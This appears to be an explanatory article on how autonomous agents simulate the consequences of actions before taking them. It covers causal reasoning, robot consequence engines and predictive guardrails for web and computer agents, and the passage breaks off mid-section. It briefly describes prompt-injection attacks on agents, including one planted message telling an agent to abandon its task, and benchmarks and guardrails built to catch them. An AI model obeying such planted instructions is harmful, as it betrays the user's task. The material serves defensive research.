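# What-if simulation in autonomous agents: predicting, explaining and weighing the risk of actions at run time

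## What an agent does when it asks "what if"

An autonomous agent, such as a robot or a program that carries out tasks on a computer, can use what-if simulation to choose its actions. It tries the available actions in a model of its surroundings and compares the results before acting. The same model can later help explain a failure. Engineers build these models in many forms, including physics simulators, sets of equations and neural networks, and some now use a language model that predicts in text what will happen next.

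The idea of what-if simulation is older than the machines that use it. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, called such organisms Popperian creatures, after Karl Popper's remark that foresight "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Dennett contrasted them with Skinnerian creatures, which learn by actually trying actions and may not survive an early error.

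In this example, a software agent's disk is almost full. The agent can delete old logs, archive them, or wait and ask the owner. An audit job will run overnight and will need the logs with probability 0.10. If the job needs archived logs, it fails to find them with probability 0.2. It also fails for reasons unrelated to the logs with probability 0.05. All three events are independent. A failed audit counts as a loss of 100 units, archiving as a loss of 2, and waiting as a loss of 6 because of the delay.

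### Four questions

The agent's simplest question is *what will happen?* It uses facts it has observed to forecast others, much as a shop can forecast from past sales that a customer who buys toothpaste will also buy floss. This is written P(y | x), the probability of y given that x has been observed. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) calls this level of knowledge "association", or seeing, and places it at the bottom of a three-level hierarchy.

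*What would happen if I did this?* is a question about intervention. Pearl writes it as P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets X to x. This can differ widely from P(y | x), the probability of y when X is merely observed to be x. Suppose the owner has cleaned this disk many times, deleting logs only after checking that the audit would not need them. The records show audits failing after 5 percent of deletions, so P(failure | delete) is 0.05. The agent has not made this check. If it deletes the logs, the audit will fail if it needs them or if something else goes wrong with it, and P(failure | do(delete)) is 0.145, almost three times as high. Pearl argues that passive observation alone cannot answer a question about intervention, however much data there is. One also needs assumptions about what causes what, or an experiment.

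*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives multi-armed bandits, programs that try options repeatedly and record the results, as the typical machine-learning method at the level of doing. A bandit program would learn the figure of 0.145 by deleting logs night after night and counting the ruined audits. With a correct model, the agent can calculate the figure without ruining any audits.

To answer *What explains what I see?*, an agent reasons from an effect back to a hidden cause. The audit has failed, and the agent has to work out whether the job needed the missing logs or broke by itself. Philosophers call this kind of inference abduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, divides it into generating hypotheses and selecting the most plausible one. The conclusion is never certain, and it depends on which hypotheses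 the agent considers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) discusses the objection that the chosen hypothesis may be only "the best of a bad lot". If an expired password stopped the audit and the agent never thought of passwords, it will reach a wrong answer however carefully it compares its two hypotheses.

Finally, the agent can ask what would have happened in a single past case had it acted otherwise. For example, if it deleted the logs and the audit failed, it can ask whether the audit would have passed had it archived them instead. Pearl writes such a counterfactual as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. The failure after deletion makes it more likely that the audit needed the logs, so the agent can't reuse the risk it would have calculated for archiving before it acted. It must first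 use what happened to update its beliefs about the conditions at the time, a step Pearl calls abduction.

In Pearl's hierarchy, a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and observations, but the reverse does not hold. Even a perfect drug trial cannot show how the patients who took the drug would have fared without it, because nobody can rerun the trial on the same people in the same condition. Pearl places explanatory questions at different levels. What a symptom tells a doctor about a disease belongs to "seeing", the observational level, while whether aspirin cured a headache belongs to "imagining", the counterfactual level. An agent may therefore be able to identify a likely fault from probabilities alone, but to show that the fault caused the damage, it has to consider what would have happened without the fault.

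### Internal models, rollouts and horizons

To answer such questions without acting, an agent needs an internal model that predicts what follows from a state and an action. Researchers more often call this a "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls that term "surprisingly ambiguous" because researchers apply it to learned simulators, video generators and sometimes any system that acts sensibly. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) separates explicit models, which can be run forward step by step, from implicit ones, which hold predictive regularities but have no separate part to run. For what-if simulation, a model must at least be able to take a proposed action and return a prediction.

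An agent can use one model to answer several questions at once. Oh illustrates this with a photograph of a diver in mid-air. A viewer infers the pool outside the frame, expects a splash within a second or two, and immediately sees what would happen if there were no water below.

A model need not resemble the thing it represents, or cover all of it. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like a tide but adds up oscillations as tides do. For the disk, three probabilities and a rule for combining them may be enough. Craik also thought that any working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the process it imitates. An agent that relies on a model therefore has to consider whether it breaks down in ways that matter to the decision.

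Many models predict one step at a time. They take the present state and a candidate action, which is one the agent is considering but has not yet taken, and return the next state. The agent can feed that prediction back into the model repeatedly to produce a rollout, which is one simulated course of events. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) defines an N-step rollout as the one-step prediction applied N times. Oh reserves the word "trajectory" for a sequence of events in the real environment, which is useful because the two look alike when written down. When chance affects the outcome, rollouts from the same starting point differ, so the agent runs many of them. For example, about 1,450 of 10,000 rollouts that begin with deleting the logs should end in a failed audit.

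A rollout's horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, that it covers. In one set-up in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), a language model acts as the world model. It describes what the agent is likely to observe next and chooses how far to look ahead, from zero to five steps. The horizon can change which action the agent takes. If the disk agent looks only one hour ahead, no rollout reaches the overnight audit. Deleting then has a predicted cost of 0, archiving 2 and waiting 6, so the agent deletes the logs even though all its predictions are correct.

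An agent can also have predictive knowledge without ever using it to simulate what would happen. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof recovers this model from the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model. Both results concern what an outsider could extract from a policy, so experiments are needed to determine whether the agent consults such predictions before it acts.

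### From prediction to decision

Predictions do not choose an action by themselves. The usual bridge is risk, and official definitions of risk combine two quantities. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, gives risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards institute, likewise uses a composite of probability and magnitude, though it allows the consequences to be good as well as bad. For an agent's calculations it is clearer to keep the two apart, and to let risk mean the probability of a specified harm if the agent takes a given action:

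risk(a) = P(harm | s, do(a))

Here s is the present state, as far as the agent knows it, and a is a candidate action. The agent estimates this quantity for each candidate. It can then set a threshold and reject every action whose risk lies above it. Alternatively, it can bring in severity and choose the action with the lowest expected loss:

expected loss(a) = cost of a + risk(a) × cost of the harm

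A threshold may leave several actions to choose from, or none. *Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) describes a design for safer robots that handles both cases. The consequence evaluator passes all the safe actions to the robot's ordinary controller, which selects the one that best serves its task. If no action is safe, the evaluator rates how dangerous each one is and passes on the least unsafe.

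In the disk example, if the agent deletes the logs, the audit succeeds only if it neither breaks by itself nor needs them, so the risk of failure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145. If the agent archives the logs, they cause a failure only if the audit needs them and then misses them, which has probability 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069. If the agent waits, the only risk is the 0.05 chance that the audit breaks by itself.

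| Candidate action | Risk of audit failure | Expected cost of failure | Cost of the action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the logs | 0.145 | 14.5 | 0 | 14.5 |
| Archive the logs | 0.069 | 6.9 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Wait and ask | 0.05 | 5.0 | 6 | 11.0 |

Archiving wins, even though waiting is safer, because the extra safety costs more than it is worth at these prices. A risk threshold can lead to a different choice from the same risks. A threshold of 0.10 rules out deletion and leaves the agent to choose between archiving and waiting on other grounds. A threshold of 0.06 leaves only waiting, and one of 0.04 rules out every option, because the audit job's chance of breaking is higher than that whatever the agent does. In that last case, the agent needs either Winfield's fallback or a rule that counts only the risk the agent's action adds, which is 0.095 for deletion and 0.019 for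 archiving.

Archiving is the best choice if the chance that the audit needs the logs is between about 0.026 and 0.21. Deletion would be best below that range, and waiting would be best above it. The agent's estimate of 0.10 could therefore be wrong by a factor of two in either direction without changing the right choice. An agent whose options were more closely matched would have less room for error.

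### The agent inside its own model

The 0.2 may depend partly on the agent's own habits, which the calculation has so far left out. Suppose the agent files archives by date, while the audit job searches by project name. An agent whose model included its own filing habits could predict the problem, and could trace a failure back to those habits afterwards.

Introspection, in the sense that matters for what-if simulation, means that an agent uses a model that includes itself (its body, decision rule or knowledge) to predict or explain its own behaviour. Winfield defines an internal model as a representation of both the system itself and its current surroundings. In his design, a copy of the real robot's controller runs the simulated robot, which should therefore react as the real one would.

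In AI, "introspection" can also mean trying to read what is going on inside a neural network from the activity of its units. Model-based introspection does not require this, because a robot can have a useful model of itself as a body with wheels, sensors and a few rules without access to the internal activity of the program that steers it. Nor does a self-model amount to consciousness. Winfield argues that it accounts for the "self" in "self-aware", but that any claim to awareness has to rest on how the robot behaves in situations that are new to it. *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023) describes reflection more broadly, as a process that notices what an agent is considering, explores the thought, and can stop the action in view of ethical, social or longer-term concerns. A self-model could supply this process with predictions, but the concerns would have to come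 from elsewhere. A complete self-model is also a problem in principle, because it would have to include the agent's own use of that model, and so on without end.

### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about where an agent should get the numbers in the table and whether it should rely on them at all, though few would object to the arithmetic. Some would have the agent simulate every action before taking it, because many dangers show up only in the consequences. Others want a structural causal model, a set of equations with one for each variable and all the uncertainty in background variables, because it lets the agent use evidence from a past failure to estimate what would have happened if it had acted differently. Those who prefer to bound harm trust forecasts less, and would ask for the highest plausible chance that the audit needs the logs. If the agent cannot rule out a chance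 of 0.3, archiving could have an expected loss of 12.7, and waiting, at 11.0, becomes the cautious choice.

People also disagree about how to explain a failure. An engineer can reason back from the symptoms, using a model of how each part should behave. With software, the engineer can also restore the recorded run to an earlier state, change one step, and let it continue. This replay provides another run of the same case, which Pearl's drug trial could not, provided that the restored state is complete and chance events come out the same way.

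The value of what-if simulation depends much on how reliable its predictions are. Small errors can build up over a long rollout, and a harm that occurs once in a million rollouts will probably not appear in ten thousand. Good predictions can also be wasted if the agent ignores or misreads them. Researchers disagree about how far an agent can model itself, because it must predict its own next decision. Simulation also takes time and computing power, and a problem such as a filling disk can get worse while the simulation runs.

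## The case for simulating every action before taking it

Engineers usually try to make robots safe by listing everything that could go wrong and building a safe response to each hazard into the robot's controller. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, argue that the weakness of this method is that the designer has to anticipate every hazard, including whatever the people around the robot might do. That may be feasible for a robot arm behind a fence, but it is much harder for a robot that carries linen through a hospital.

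A simulator doesn't need such a list, because it predicts events from how things move. Suppose a trolley rolls down a corridor just as a nurse steps backwards out of a doorway. Probably no designer wrote a rule for that combination, but a robot that has the position and speed of both can simulate the next few seconds and predict that the gap ahead of it will close. Its designer still has to define harm, for instance as any contact with a person, but that definition is far shorter than a list of all the ways contact can happen.

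The same reasoning favours simulating every action, not just those that look dangerous, because the agent would again need a list to decide which ones do. This works only if the simulator includes whatever causes the danger (one without wet floors will never predict a slip) and finishes before the robot has to move.

### Inside the consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a working version of Winfield's design on a small wheeled robot called the e-puck. They call its simulating part a consequence engine. It runs the same loop about twice a second:

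1. A tracking system reports the position and heading of the robot and of everything else that moves, and the engine copies this scene into a simulator.
2. The engine takes one candidate action and runs the simulator forward. The simulated robot runs on a copy of the real controller, and the other actors have models too, so they swerve around walls, the robot and each other.
3. An evaluator checks the simulated paths for harm to the robot and to the others, and scores each outcome.
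4. The engine returns to the original scene and repeats these steps for the next candidate action.
5. When it has tried them all, a set of safety rules combines the scores and inhibits the bad actions, leaving the rest to the robot's ordinary controller.

Winfield explains in *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014) that what counts as bad depends on the robot's purpose, and could mean unsafe, unethical, or not allowed under an industry standard.

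The simulator, an off-the-shelf program called Stage, ran about 600 times faster than real time on a laptop that communicated with the robot over WiFi. Half a second of computing therefore bought 300 seconds of simulated time, which the group divided among the candidate actions:

0.5 s × 600 = 300 s = 30 actions × 10 s

An e-puck at top speed covers a metre in ten seconds, enough to get out of another robot's way. Thirty actions are not many, since a grid of 6 by 5 destinations uses them all. Blum and colleagues later saved time by skipping destinations and robots outside an "attention area", which extends further ahead of the robot than behind it.

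Even with more computing power, the best horizon would be finite. Prediction errors grow with the horizon, and Blum and colleagues note that a robot looking infinitely far ahead would almost certainly find danger at the end of every action and stop moving altogether. Their robot adjusted the horizon separately for each action, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. After a safe result, it looked 50 percent further ahead the next time. After a dangerous one, it cut the horizon by 20 percent and immediately reran the simulation. An action can pass this second simulation simply because the danger now lies beyond the horizon. The robot can tolerate this because it replans every half second, so it will normally detect a collision 12 seconds away again while there is still time to avoid it. An agent about to take a single irreversible step cannot rely on replanning in this way.

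### The robot, the human and the hole

Winfield and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why the engine scores outcomes for others as well as for the robot. A robot and a human are heading for a hole. The robot can sense the hole and has four candidate actions. The engine scores each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a low-speed collision scoring 4.

| Robot's action | Outcome for the robot | Outcome for the human | What happens |
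|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous to the human. Here the human's scores differ, so the robot steers right and bumps into her. A robot with a fixed rule against touching people would stand still and let her fall. Whether a collision is harmful depends on what would happen without it, so checking only the collision is not enough.

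The scores don't separate how bad an outcome is from how likely it is. The engine runs only one rollout per action, so it has no probabilities, and a predicted fall into the hole scores 10 however likely the fall is. Suppose the human had a 70 percent chance of noticing the hole in time. If the scores are treated as losses, her expected loss when the robot stands still would be 0.3 × 10 = 3, less than the 4 for a certain collision, so the robot should stand still.

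### Rescue experiments

Winfield and colleagues then tested the scenario in an arena of 220 by 180 cm, with a virtual hole 60 cm square. A second e-puck, standing in for the human, drove straight ahead and avoided obstacles but could not sense the hole. For these tests the group replaced the two-branch rule with a weighted sum. One term drew the robot towards its goal, and a stronger one drew it towards any robot in danger.

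In the first trial the robot was alone, and its goal lay on the far side of the hole. It drove round the hole every time. In the second trial the stand-in headed for the hole, and the robot left its own route and drove into the stand-in's path. This triggered the stand-in's obstacle avoidance, which turned the stand-in away from the hole. The rescue succeeded in every run, and the robot then returned to its route and reached its goal.

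The third trial added a second stand-in, placed so that both would be in danger at about the same time. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports that in 33 runs the robot saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield writes that in the runs where the robot saved neither, it clearly had time to save one. The videos showed it starting towards one stand-in, detecting the danger to the other, and turning round until it was too late to save either. The group had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought such a rule was a matter for ethicists.

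The robot's indecision came from how it used its forecasts, so a more accurate simulator would not have cured it. The engine had already detected both dangers. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, trace the indecision to a lack of lasting memory, since the robot chose again every half second with no record of its last decision. They add that remembering the first decision and sticking to it would be "just as bad". That seems too harsh if we simply count rescues. The robot saved 22 stand-ins in 33 runs. If there was always time to reach one, a robot that finished its first rescue before considering the second should have saved at least 33.

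Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to small humanoid NAO robots. Their "Ethical Layer" simulates an action using models of the robot's controller, the human and the world, whereas earlier designs for ethical robots mostly used logic to check the action against fixed constraints. In principle it can examine goals ("deliver the package to room 221") as well as movements, by working out which movements a goal would lead to. In four experiments with simple scenes, the robot kept a second NAO, again in the role of the human, from harm. Vanderelst and Winfield expect the human to be the hardest part to model, but they think the model needs only as much detail as the robot's job requires. For example, a driverless car would need to predict where pedestrians walk, but would need little information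 about their tastes.

### The corridor experiment

The rescue trials had no control group of robots without the consequence engine, but Blum and colleagues tested a robot both with and without it. An e-puck had to travel two metres along a corridor one metre wide while five others drove about at random. They measured a "danger ratio", the share of the journey during which another robot was within 22 cm. The robot used the consequence engine in one condition, while in the baseline it drove straight for the goal and used its infrared sensors to dodge obstacles. They completed 54 pairs of runs with real robots and 88 in simulation, starting both runs in each pair from the same random arrangement.

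| Real robots, mean per run | Reactive baseline | Consequence engine |
|---|---|---|
| Danger ratio | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Distance covered | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |

The engine cut the time in danger by about nine tenths, but made the journey 37 percent longer and 61 percent slower. In the simulated runs it cut danger from 22.3 to 0.3 percent, which is unsurprising because the same simulator produced both the forecasts and the "real" events.

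The crowding is the result's strongest support for simulating every action. The other robots kept bouncing off the walls and one another in the narrow space, so extending each robot's current course in a straight line would often have given the wrong prediction. The simulator accounted for these interactions without any rule about them.

However, the robot with the engine had better information than the baseline robot. It received the exact position of every other robot from a motion-capture system, while the baseline robot's sensors reached only a few centimetres and could not detect most intrusions into the 22 cm zone. Some of the engine's advantage must come from this difference, and a reactive robot with the same tracking data would have been a fairer baseline. The danger ratio also measures closeness, not crashes, which the baseline robot's obstacle avoidance already prevented.

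The engine also had the advantage of running exactly the same program code as the five robots whose movements it predicted, which would be difficult to reproduce among people. Blum and colleagues accept that the gap is large for human beings, but point out that simple models describe pedestrians fairly well in some situations, including panics. They also ran only one engine at a time. Two robots with engines might keep moving to the same side, like two people meeting on a pavement, because each engine would predict the other robot's movements as if that robot had no engine.

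### What a proof can cover

Experiments cover only the situations that someone stages. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking, in which one program explores every possible execution of another to test whether a stated property always holds. This requires a finite number of states, so they rewrote the engine in a language suited to the checker and replaced the arena with a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, while each of two humans had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

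They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that no human ever fell, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person in danger. They did prove that a human did not fall if the robot registered that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. Using a second, probabilistic checker, they calculated that the first human never fell and the second fell with probability 0.719. The difference arose because the robot's opening move always took it to the same far corner, before either human was visibly in danger.

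Dennis and colleagues then checked the engine independently of any particular scene. They gave it four abstract actions, and for each action the checker tried every combination of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, and robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 for all four actions. In every case the engine followed its priorities. It selected an action predicted to drop the human into the hole only if every other action was predicted to do the same.

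This second proof holds for any robot that uses the engine, in any surroundings, but it covers only how the engine chooses an action from the forecasts. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the human will stop in time, the engine will follow its rules correctly and still choose the wrong action. Dennis and colleagues mention two more limits. The simulation covers only one action, so the engine may choose a harmless action that leaves the robot in a position where every next action harms someone. The priorities are also crude, because a human's interests always come first. The robot would let itself be destroyed to avoid moving slightly too close to a person.

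### Web agents that imagine the next page

The argument also applies to software agents, and in one way it is stronger for them, because a program that shops or fills in forms on the web cannot always undo an action such as submitting an order or changing a privacy setting. In tree search, an established planning method, the agent tries several paths and backtracks from the poor ones, but this works only on websites that someone can reset.

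Web agents have no simulator like Stage, because no physics engine predicts what a website will do after a click. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed using a large language model instead, arguing that it has learned a great deal about how websites behave. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the many systems that followed, calls such a model a text world model because it returns its predictions as text.

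Gu and colleagues call their system WebDreamer. At each step it goes through three stages:

- **Proposing.** The language model samples several likely actions for the current page, then discards those that seem irrelevant.
- **Imagining.** For each remaining action, the model writes a short description of what would change on the page. To look further ahead, it can imagine a next action on that page and describe its effect too.
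- **Scoring.** The model rates each imagined course of events as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages several ratings and executes the action with the highest score.

The agent then observes the real page and starts again. In one example, the task is to find a disk in an online shop, and the agent can click on "Office Products", click on "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. Clicking on "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8.

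WebDreamer, with GPT-4o (a 2024 OpenAI model) in both roles, completed 23.6 percent of 233 tasks on VisualWebArena, a set of test websites. A reactive agent, which acts on the current page without simulating, completed 17.6 percent, and tree search completed 26.2 percent. On real websites, where tree search was impossible, simulation raised the success rate from 26 to 37 percent on one set of 100 tasks and from 20.2 to 25.0 percent on another set of 104, a gain of only five tasks. On VisualWebArena's classified-ads site, the average task took 68 seconds without simulation, 184 with it, and 749 with tree search.

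The gains depended on which model simulated the outcomes. When Gu and colleagues used a small open model, success on two of the three test sets fell slightly below the reactive agent's. After further training on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, the same model came close to GPT-4o. A short horizon worked best, and all these results come from simulating one step ahead.

WebDreamer's score measures only progress on the task, which is a more basic limitation for safety. An action that completed the task and also published the user's home address could still score 1.0.

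### Reactive and predictive guardrails

A guardrail is a separate check that reviews an agent's proposed action and can stop it. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls a guardrail reactive if it evaluates an action using only the action itself and the present state. The paper proposes a predictive guardrail, which forecasts the action's consequences and evaluates those. One of its examples matches the full disk in the opening section. An agent deletes logs, which seems harmless at the time but leaves a later audit with nothing to trace. In another example, an agent setting up a software project changes the version of the Python programming language that the whole operating system relies on. The project runs, but essential services break, and repairing them may require a full reinstallation.

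The practical case for predicting an action's outcome is that a language model may overlook a delayed consequence when asked whether the action is safe, but find it when it first has to write down what the action would lead to. The guardrail still works from the same screen and the same action, so a good enough reactive check could in principle reach the same verdicts without a prediction.

Their system, SafePred, begins with written safety policies. A language model extracts the rules from them and merges duplicates. It also adds a general rule that each action must serve the user's task. The system then works as follows:

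1. The agent proposes one or more candidate actions.
2. For each action a, a language model acting as the world model receives the screen, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen, and a long-term prediction of what the action will do to the task, such as advancing it or creating an obstacle that nobody can undo.
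3. The same model lists the rules that these consequences would violate and explains why. A fixed formula turns the list into a score r(a).
4. The action passes if r(a) ≤ τ, where τ is a preset threshold. The agent chooses among the actions that pass.
5. If none passes, the world model writes guidance on what would go wrong and what to do instead. The agent revises its plan and proposes again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

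The long-term prediction gives the outcome directly, without predicting the states in between, so it is not a rollout. Chen and colleagues chose this because step-by-step predictions tend to drift. The score r(a) rates how serious the predicted violations are and is not a probability. Their published algorithm does not specify what happens when every attempt fails, a case in which Winfield's robot would take the least dangerous action.

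In a sample output, the agent had to indent some lines of code, but an attacker had planted a message on the screen telling it to stop. When the agent was about to give up, SafePred predicted that doing so would end the task permanently, cited two violated rules, gave a score of 0.8 and advised the agent to ignore the message and indent the lines.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks. WASP consists of prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a web page to take control of the agent. OS-Harm also includes prompt injections, as well as tasks in which the agent may do damage by mistake. The agent ran on GPT-4o. SafePred ran on a larger model, Qwen3-Max, as did HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail that also gives feedback.

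| Protection | OS-Harm: kept to the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: kept to the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Safety rules in the prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

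SafePred had the best result in every column and made the agent both safer and more useful. In most cases, simple safety prompts improved compliance but made the agent worse at its task.

These figures are weaker evidence for foresight than they appear. Chen and colleagues classify all the risks in WASP as short-term, so the large gains there do not come from catching delayed harm. The unprotected agent already followed the rules in 41 of the 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, and SafePred raised this to 44. The general safety prompt also reached 44, but the agent then completed only one task. The paper gives SafePred's success rate on these tasks as 35.0 percent, which is its figure for the whole benchmark. The other published numbers imply 11 successes out of 44, or 25 percent, compared with 10 without protection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few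 delayed or cumulative harms.

In another of their tests, guardrails only had to label each recorded step on WASP as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6 percent of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5 percent. This one-point difference in detection can hardly explain the 21-point difference in completed tasks. Most of that gain probably came from the guidance, which gives the agent a way to continue. The tests allowed the agent just one candidate action at a time, so they show the value of predicting and revising but do not test the comparison of alternatives that gives what-if simulation its name. SafePred roughly tripled the running time, as HarmonyGuard did, and nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed. An independent study, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), found the benefits of such systems less dependable.

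SafePred also reintroduces a list, this time of rules. It can recognise a bad outcome only if a rule describes it, and Chen and colleagues found that it failed when the rules were vague. This is still better than listing dangerous actions, because one rule against exposing passwords covers every way a password might leak.

### Prediction without words

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that language models are too slow for this work. In their tests, SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds to check a single action. They also argue that a written forecast can omit the detail that safety depends on. DreamGuard therefore predicts numbers instead of text. A frozen language model converts the task, the current observation and the proposed action into vectors, and a small recurrent network then predicts the numerical state that would follow the action. The network updates a memory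 of fixed size at each step, so the hundredth step takes no more computation than the first.

The network computes two scores from the predicted state. The immediate-hazard score estimates whether the action itself would cause harm, and the prefix-risk score estimates whether the run so far is heading for harm. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link to it. Only the last step exposes the file, but the earlier ones should already raise the prefix-risk score.

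To teach the network this, Lin and colleagues labelled the first hazardous step in each unsafe run and gave the steps shortly before it a target that shrinks with distance. For a step d steps before the hazard, with d from 1 to 3, the target is

exp(−(d − 1) / 1.5)

This gives 1 for the step just before the hazard, 0.51 for the one before that and 0.26 for the third. Earlier steps get 0. Since a single early sign is weak evidence, DreamGuard also averages the prefix-risk score over time in two ways, one with a longer memory than the other. It then combines the two averages with the immediate-hazard score by a "noisy-or" rule, which in its usual form is

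S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

where the p's are the three weighted scores. With scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, S is 0.62, so several moderate warnings can add up to a serious one.

DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate-hazard score reaches one threshold, holds it for a cautious response if S reaches another, and otherwise lets it pass. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds from the highest scores in safe runs, so that only a chosen share of safe runs would set off an alarm.

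DreamGuard's checks took an average of 25 milliseconds. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of risks that build up over several steps, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3 percent of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps early, and raised a false alarm in 3.7 percent of safe runs. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, and the training data also came from SafetyDrift. On another benchmark, ASSE-Security, DreamGuard intervened early in 34.8 percent of unsafe runs, though the hazards in that benchmark tend to be immediate and leave less time for a warning.

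Lin and colleagues also tested several guardrails on a live agent based on GPT-5.1, using 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases with simulated tools. The safety rate was 18.75 percent without a guardrail, 41.67 percent with SafePred and 72.92 percent with DreamGuard. In the harmless cases, the agent's utility rate was 94.23 percent without a guardrail, 67.31 percent with SafePred and 90.38 percent with DreamGuard. TS-Guard, which Lin and colleagues class as mainly reactive, came closest to DreamGuard. It had the same utility rate and a safety rate of 66.67 percent, a difference of three cases out of 48.

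Removing prediction and leaving everything else in place is a better test of its value. When Lin and colleagues had DreamGuard score the current state instead of the predicted one, it caught almost as many unsafe runs on ASSE-Security (76.1 percent, against 77.2 with prediction), but its false alarm rate rose from 9.8 to 25.4 percent. Predicting one step ahead mainly helped it recognise harmless actions. This matters in practice because people tend to switch off a guardrail that keeps interrupting them.

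DreamGuard is fast, but it gives the agent no explanation and suggests no safer action, so it cannot supply the guidance that seems to have helped SafePred most. It also weakens the argument that simulation can catch unforeseen dangers. A physics simulator can predict a collision with an object that nobody has described as dangerous, provided that it has the object's shape and speed. DreamGuard, by contrast, learned what a hazard is from labelled examples, so a new danger has to resemble them in some way for the network to react. Some of that learning carried over to the three benchmarks outside its training data, where DreamGuard flagged about three quarters of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 10 to 29 percent of the safe ones.

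## The case for counterfactual reasoning with a causal model

DreamGuard learns which patterns tend to precede a hazard. Judea Pearl and others argue that patterns alone cannot show what an action would change, or what a different action would have changed. In the disk example, a program trained on the owner's records would estimate the risk of deletion at 0.05 instead of the agent's 0.145, and another thousand such records would only reduce the uncertainty around that estimate.

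A simulator avoids this mistake if it predicts an action's consequences regardless of who takes the action. But if the agent deletes, the audit fails, and the agent then simulates archiving instead, it gets 0.069 again, because the simulation doesn't take the failure into account. To learn from the failure, the agent needs a model that separates its choice from the conditions it faced.

### Structural causal models

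*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives the standard definition of a structural causal model, which can be used for counterfactual reasoning. The model contains observed variables, background variables with known probabilities, and an equation for each observed variable that calculates it from its direct causes and its own background variables. All the randomness is in the background variables, so once their values are fixed, the equations determine every observed variable.

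The disk example needs three background variables, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false):

- N: the audit needs the logs (probability 0.10)
- B: the audit breaks by itself (probability 0.05)
- M: the audit cannot find archived logs (probability 0.20)

A is the action, L is 1 if the logs are out of the audit's reach, and F is 1 if the audit fails:

L = 1 if A is "delete", M if A is "archive", 0 if A is "wait"

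F = B or (N and L)

The action A also has an equation, which for the owner is "delete if N = 0, otherwise wait". To represent an intervention, we replace this equation with the chosen action and leave the other equations alone. This explains the two figures for deletion. Under the owner's equation, a deletion is evidence that N = 0, so the audit can fail only by breaking, with probability 0.05. Under "A = delete", the deletion is no longer evidence about N, so the probability that N ≠ 0 stays at 0.10 and the risk becomes 0.145.

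### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. In the example, the agent deleted the logs and the audit failed. The agent then asks what would have happened if it had archived the logs instead.

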